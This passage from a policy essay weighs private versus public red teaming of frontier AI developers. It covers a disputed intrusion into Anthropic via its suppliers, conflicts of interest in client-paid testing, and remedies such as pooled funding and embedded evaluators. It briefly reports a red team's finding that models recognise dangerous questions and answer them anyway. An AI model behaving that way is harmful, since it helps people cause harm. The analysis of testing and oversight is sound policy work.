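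Outsiders cannot settle the argument about the rules without Cathedral's activity logs. The argument about severity is a little easier to settle. Alex Stamos, by then chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought connected outside software was a difficult risk for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

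Anthropic is right that losing some salary records is far less serious than losing a model. The messages about advanced models could be more serious, because they may have revealed training techniques. Without knowing their contents, nobody outside the two companies can judge how much an intelligence service would have gained from them. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company ended the access the same day. That is a better result than in many of the British bank tests, although it is unclear how much the monitoring missed.

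A contracted exercise would probably have avoided part of this quarrel. The two companies could have agreed beforehand whether suppliers' products were in scope, how much data the testers could open and what records they had to keep. They would also have needed the suppliers' consent to attack the suppliers' servers, since Anthropic can authorise attacks only on its own.

Cathedral's incentives also differed from those of a hired team, which may play down its findings to win repeat business. Cathedral sells security to others, so a dramatic account of breaking into a famous AI company is good advertising. Anthropic had a reason to minimise the same event because it had customers to reassure.

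### What a private firm does better

Private firms can move quickly. Cathedral was months old when it found a weakness that Anthropic had missed. But speed also depends on the partner. DualChem took twenty months, during which the government's centre was given a new mandate and changed its name twice.

Pay is a clearer advantage. A private firm can offer engineers far more than the US centre does, and hire them without waiting for Congress. It can also keep their skills current by giving them practice on one new model after another, which matters because last year's attacks may no longer work.

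Working for several developers helps a red team spot flaws that their models share. Because Scale had tested about 30 models, it could see that models recognise dangerous questions and answer them anyway. A developer testing only its own model might have taken this for a quirk of its training. Confidentiality limits the benefit, since a firm that finds a flaw at one company usually can't describe it to the next, but its staff will still know where to look.

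### What the client can spoil

The client can weaken a test without telling the testers what to write in their report, for example by giving them only two weeks, forbidding them to deceive employees, or excluding the building that houses its most important computers. Gekker and colleagues report that organisations often give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may do, or fail to make anyone fix the problems the teams find. People who sell red teaming have an interest in larger tests, but they are also well placed to know about these problems.

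*Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues more broadly that because a company can choose which threats to test for, red teaming can become "security theater" that the company points to whenever the public is worried. The risk is real, but the Opus 4.5 card is a counterexample, because a company that only wanted to reassure people would not have published an attack success rate of one in three.

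Financial auditing shows the danger of having clients pay for their own scrutiny. Arthur Andersen audited both Enron and WorldCom, two American companies that collapsed after accounting frauds, and in 2000 it earned about as much from Enron for other services as for the audit. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to oversee auditors, required lead audit partners to rotate and restricted the consulting that a firm may sell to companies it audits. Listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors under the Act.

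AI red teaming has no such board, and it lacks much of what auditors can rely on, such as agreed accounting rules. If a red team says it failed to steal a model's weights, readers need to know how many people tried, for how long and with what help.

Private testers also know less than governments about the most dangerous attackers. A company can pay for clearances, but an agency still has to share its secrets with the people who hold them. Anthropic needed NNSA for that reason, and Banerjee and Aarne would leave attacks on networks to intelligence agencies. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial service can fully simulate a highly resourced state. A clean report from a private team may therefore be good evidence that a company can resist criminals, but poor evidence that it can resist an SL5 attacker.

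A red team that works for several developers also becomes a target, because its files may contain routes into each client's network, along with the passwords and tools that worked. Cathedral got into Anthropic through the company's suppliers, and a red team is a supplier too. The client can reduce the danger by keeping the reports on its own systems and making the testers delete their copies, though the testers may still remember what they found.

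### Five remedies and their costs

Several proposals would still use private firms' expertise but give the AI company less control. The staff costs in the table are illustrative and based on IFP's estimate that a government specialist costs about $351,000 a year, including overheads. Private firms would probably charge more.

| Remedy | Main improvement | Cost in money | Other cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
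| Common red-team specifications | A client can't quietly shrink the test | About $1.8 million for ten testers over six months | More disruption for the company |
| Licensed verifiers | An official can exclude poor testers | $100 million for the US centre's work as a whole, plus developers' fees | Too few qualified firms at first |
| Pooled payment | Testers don't depend on the client's goodwill | The usual fees, plus a body to manage the fund | The client loses its choice of tester |
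| FFRDC assessors | Cleared staff with no developers as clients | About $3.5 million a year for ten specialists | Extra time, and less capacity for other government work |
| Evaluators inside companies | They see problems between scheduled tests | About $3.5 million a year for two people at each of five developers | More people with sensitive access |

**Common specifications** would be the easiest place to start. Gekker and colleagues want them to set the team's size, expertise, time and permitted methods for each level of attacker. To simulate attacks by the most capable states, testers would begin with advantages such as an employee's password, entry to the building and knowledge of the system's design. Gekker and colleagues suggest fixing urgent flaws within two weeks and high-priority ones within four, followed by a new test. Companies might reject rules that are too rigid, but if the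 rules were vague, they could buy a weak test and still claim to have complied.

Writing the document would cost far less than following it. RAND's SL4 attacker has a hundred people for a year. That is twenty times the labour in the table's example and would cost about $35 million at the same rate. Giving testers a head start, as CBEST does with leg-ups, is much cheaper than paying for that labour.

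**Licensed verifiers** would audit AI models under the draft Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to Transformer, the draft would move the US testing centre out of NIST, keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee these private auditors. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. This requirement is weaker than CBEST's, where supervisors track the repairs. The threat of losing a licence could still deter misconduct by auditors, as accreditation does under CBEST.

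The $100 million would be ten times the centre's maximum appropriation for 2026. The bill's sponsors had not introduced it when Transformer described it, and it had lost most Democrats' support because of a section overriding state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan have tried to pass parts of the bill separately, so the licensing scheme could return in another bill.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls on the government to require independent evaluation. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's own tests and risk reports. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. This would exempt small developers but leave evaluators with few clients, which would make them reluctant to offend any of them.

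**Pooled payment** deals with that dependence more directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and its manager would choose and pay the testers, so a red team would not lose its next job over a harsh report. If five developers each paid $4 million a year, the fund would have $20 million a year for tests.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a similar proposal from Anthropic, under which developers must hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. But the evaluator's fee is itself a financial tie, so assignment would work better if the fee came from a common fund.

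An experiment in another kind of auditing supports the idea. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had some pollution auditors randomly assigned to factories and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors rechecked part of their work. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully than those whom factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the pool alone. Random assignment would also be harder in AI, where only a few firms may be able to do a particular test.

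Assessors from federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) would not need to please AI developers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using centres with experience of both AI and cybersecurity: MITRE's national security centre, part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and Defense Department contracts, which should keep the extra cost manageable.

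The proposal concerns the NSA's benchmark under Executive Order 14409, and attacking a company's network would be a larger job. FFRDCs are independent of developers but not of the agencies that fund them, so a centre that relies on the Defense Department might hesitate to criticise a test the department designed. Capacity could be a problem too, since the Software Engineering Institute already handles the flaws reported to Gold Eagle.

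Evaluators inside companies would not need an invitation to each test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes them one of five principles for a federal law, and Amodei's earlier essay proposed giving them access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei says the White House Accord encouraged similar steps at other companies.

The idea has a precedent in nuclear power. Gekker and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at every operating reactor site. Someone who is there every day can notice a cancelled test, a new outside supplier or a warning that never reached the final report. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal tools might also have asked how well the company was controlling the software that Cathedral later used.

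Evaluators with that much access would be worth bribing or hacking, so they would need the same vetting and monitoring as employees. They might also become reluctant to embarrass the people they assess after sharing an office with them for a year. Rotating evaluators would help, but each new one would need time to learn the company's systems.

The largest difference from the nuclear inspectors is legal. A reactor's owner can't refuse the Commission's inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose to invite its evaluators. Amodei wants Congress to make the arrangement compulsory, but Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.
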